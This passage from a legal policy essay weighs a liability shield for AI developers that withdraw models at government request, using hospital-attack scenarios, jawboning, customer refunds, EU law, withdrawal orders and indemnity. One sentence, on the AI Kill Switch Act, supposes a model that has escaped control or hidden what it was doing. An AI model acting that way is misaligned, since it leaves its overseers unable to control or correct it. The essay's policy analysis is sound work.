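**A sound request.** The deputy secretary calls at eight in the evening and sends logs that show criminals using the developer's new model to attack three hospitals, with an ability that no other public model has. The developer moves its hospital customers to an older model and switches off the new one by nine. The signed document arrives the next morning, and the engineers fix the problem in six days. If customers prepay $500 million a year for the model, they get back about $8 million for the six days, and the court dismisses their other claims over the outage. The three hospitals can still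 sue over the attacks.

**A mistaken request.** This time the official honestly believes that a jailbreak is dangerous, but the jailbreak reveals only flaws that cheap models can also find. The required comparison with other models might expose the mistake before anyone signs. If it doesn't, the shield protects a developer that complies despite its engineers' doubts, because doubting the facts isn't the same as knowing they are false. The outage lasts the full 14 days, and customers get about $19 million in refunds but no compensation for lost sales. The developer might instead refuse, because complying would lose it far more revenue than the shield would save it in legal costs.

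**A politically motivated request.** An official wants to punish a developer that turned down a government contract. If the official invents an attack and the developer knows it, paragraph 4 removes the protection, which gives the developer's lawyer a good argument for refusing. But a careful official would find a real but minor flaw and describe it accurately. The developer would then be protected, and giving in would carry less legal risk than it does now. A judge might see from the comparison with other models that the request made no sense, but probably not for a week or more, and publication would come later still. The clause limits how long this kind of abuse can last but does not prevent it.

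### Pressure without legal authority

The main argument against a shield for requests is that officials could make them on a pretext. Officials need a statute to issue an order, and a court can strike it down. Requests have neither constraint, so a law that made them easier for companies to accept would encourage officials to use them instead. The Cato Institute pointed to the June shutdown as a case in which one official's decision could "silence entire models".

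The government's current dealings with developers are not reassuring. Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* how Protect Democracy, a group that litigates over the abuse of presidential power, sued to obtain the voluntary framework for reviewing models. The group argues that officials set up the framework without legal authority or oversight from Congress. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished in mid-October.

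Supporters of a shield can reply that informal pressure already works. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request without any protection, and the public learned only what the two sides chose to reveal. A shield that applied only to published requests that a senior official had signed and that stated the facts behind them would make some of this pressure visible. But officials could still make informal requests, and a developer that fears an agency more than it fears its customers would comply with those too, without any publication.

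Congress could address government pressure directly by passing the JAWBONE Act, which would let people sue agencies and officials for damages over coercion of social media, broadcasting and AI companies, with exceptions for lawful law-enforcement communications (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). The bill targets attempts to add, change or remove speech, according to AEI's *The JAWBONE Act*. An official who cited cybersecurity could therefore argue that it did not apply. It would work best against an official who asked for a shutdown because of a chatbot's political answers.

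### Customers who bear the loss

The sample clause makes customers pay for a public benefit, and they are unlikely to win compensation under the Constitution. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had taken over a steelmaker's entire output of steel plate during the First World War. The Supreme Court awarded nothing to a company with a valuable contract to buy some of that steel, holding that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it.

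For most customers the shield would change little, because the standard contracts already exclude lost profits and the clause preserves refunds. It would mainly hurt customers that negotiated better terms. If a hospital chain had paid extra for guaranteed access, Congress would be cancelling that guarantee in the kind of emergency the chain was worried about. The simplest remedy is to exempt any promise that expressly covers government requests. Developers would then charge for the promise or refuse to make it, but both sides would know whether the contract protected the customer against such requests.

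### Less careful development

In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, the Institute for Law & AI wrote that limiting ordinary injury claims through general safe harbours is "a risky bet" while the size of AI risks is uncertain and nobody has identified robust ways to reduce them. A shield that covered only losses from an AI system being unavailable would still allow injury claims, so the developer would have almost as much reason as before to prevent attacks.

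A shield makes a release slightly less risky for the developer, because withdrawing a bad model would cost it less. But in the earlier worked example, lost revenue was five times the legal liability, and that loss would still discourage a company from releasing a model it expected to withdraw.

I worry more about amendments. Once a narrow shield started moving through Congress, companies that want broad protection, like that in the Illinois bill, could try to widen it by changing only a few words, from "caused by the model's unavailability" to "relating to the request." Groups that oppose broad immunity might reasonably fight the narrow version for that reason.

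### Foreign courts

Congress cannot stop a court in Paris or Dublin from awarding damages. EU rules let a court take account of another country's law if the company has to perform the contract there and the law makes performance unlawful. An American order might qualify, but a request would not, because a company can lawfully refuse it. The shield would therefore be weakest abroad when a company complies with a request, which is the situation it is meant for.

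European law can penalise a company for doing what the US government wants. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with Bank Melli, an Iranian bank with a branch in Hamburg, after the United States restored sanctions on Iran. An EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that this ban can apply even without an order from an American official, although national courts must consider whether enforcing it would harm the company disproportionately. The regulation covers only the laws it lists, none of which concerns AI. The EU could add one that does if it came to see American AI shutdowns as a political weapon.

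Congress could tell American courts not to enforce foreign judgments over a protected withdrawal, as it did in 2010 for some foreign libel judgments. That would protect a developer's assets in the United States but not its European bank accounts. A contract term would be more useful against claims by business customers in Europe, since a court there would normally start with the contract.

### Contracts and orders as alternatives

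Contracts can settle most questions of liability without Congress. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith explains why companies already ask AI suppliers for the power to stop a system that goes wrong. The same negotiations could cover what happens when the government asks the supplier to stop the system.

Some pending bills could restrict these terms. Senator Marsha Blackburn's AI bill would ban unconscionable limits on liability in contracts for AI products, according to Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026), and the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has a part on the same subject. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies. A clause allowing a two-week suspension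 with a refund would probably survive such a ban, but a clause denying liability for suspensions regardless of the reason might be struck down.

A statutory power to order withdrawals would do more. An order would trigger the developer's right to suspend service and, if valid, override conflicting duties under state law. The statute could cover invalid orders with one more sentence: "No company is liable for complying in good faith with an order under this section, even if a court later sets it aside." Officials could give the order by telephone and confirm it in writing, so the developer would have no legal reason to wait.

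This answers much of the objection about pressure, because a court could review the order and the official would need a reason Congress had recognised. The FRONTIER Act would go further by making its procedure the only way any federal official could restrict an advanced model over an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited a lesser danger could still use export controls.

Neither bill's threshold suits the hospital example well. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would generally have to wait until the attacks had killed ten people or cost $100 million, unless the model had escaped control or hidden what it was doing. The FRONTIER Act would let them act in advance, but only to prevent a much larger disaster. A lower threshold for short orders, lasting perhaps 72 hours, would cover more emergencies without letting officials shut down a product for months.

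An official with a grudge can misuse a power to order withdrawals, just as they can misuse a request, and the developer could no longer lawfully refuse. But it could challenge the order, and its customers would know whom to blame.

### Making the government pay

An indemnity would leave customers' claims intact, and officials might think harder about a request if their own department had to find the money.

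The main obstacle is the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bans promising money that Congress has not appropriated and makes a knowing violation a crime. An open-ended promise to cover a developer's losses violates the Act because nobody can tell how large the losses will be. A promise with a fixed limit is lawful if the department has enough money available for that purpose and sets it aside.

Public Law 85-804, the 1958 statute on defence contracts, allows an exception by letting the president authorise departments to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks without regard to the money Congress has appropriated. In 1998 the Army used it to protect the maker of its anthrax vaccine. But the indemnity has to be part of a contract that helps national defence, and it covers risks from performing that contract. Withdrawing a commercial chatbot from private customers is not part of an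 ordinary federal contract. Officials could sign a standby agreement with each developer, but they would still have to explain why a software outage counts as unusually hazardous. The standard indemnity clause also covers third parties' claims for death, injury and damage to property or loss of its use, which may not include a customer's lost sales.

A new statute could avoid these problems, and it might cost little. In 2008, substitution could have cost taxpayers billions of dollars in statutory damages, but in the worked example the developer's expected liability to customers was $10 million, plus $5 million in legal fees. Congress could appropriate $100 million and let the government control any settlement, so that developers could not use public money to favor their best customers.

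A compensation fund would help customers whose contracts give them no claim, including many that an indemnity would not reach. Its administrators would have to decide how much a day without an AI service is worth. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a fund financed by BP paid about $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses, many of them for lost income, but it had to process around a million claims. A fund for AI outages would involve similar paperwork for much smaller sums. Paying hospitals and other essential services for emergency replacements would be easier to manage than compensating every shop whose chatbot stopped working.

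Developers could finance such a fund. At Anthropic's May 2026 revenue rate, a 0.1% levy would have raised about $47 million a year. Alternatively, Congress could let customers sue the government for their direct losses when a court finds that a request was unjustified. The Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for court awards against the United States, would then pay the customers without a new vote each time. This would work best for mistaken or politically motivated requests, because the developer could comply at once and the government, which was at fault, would pay for the losses.
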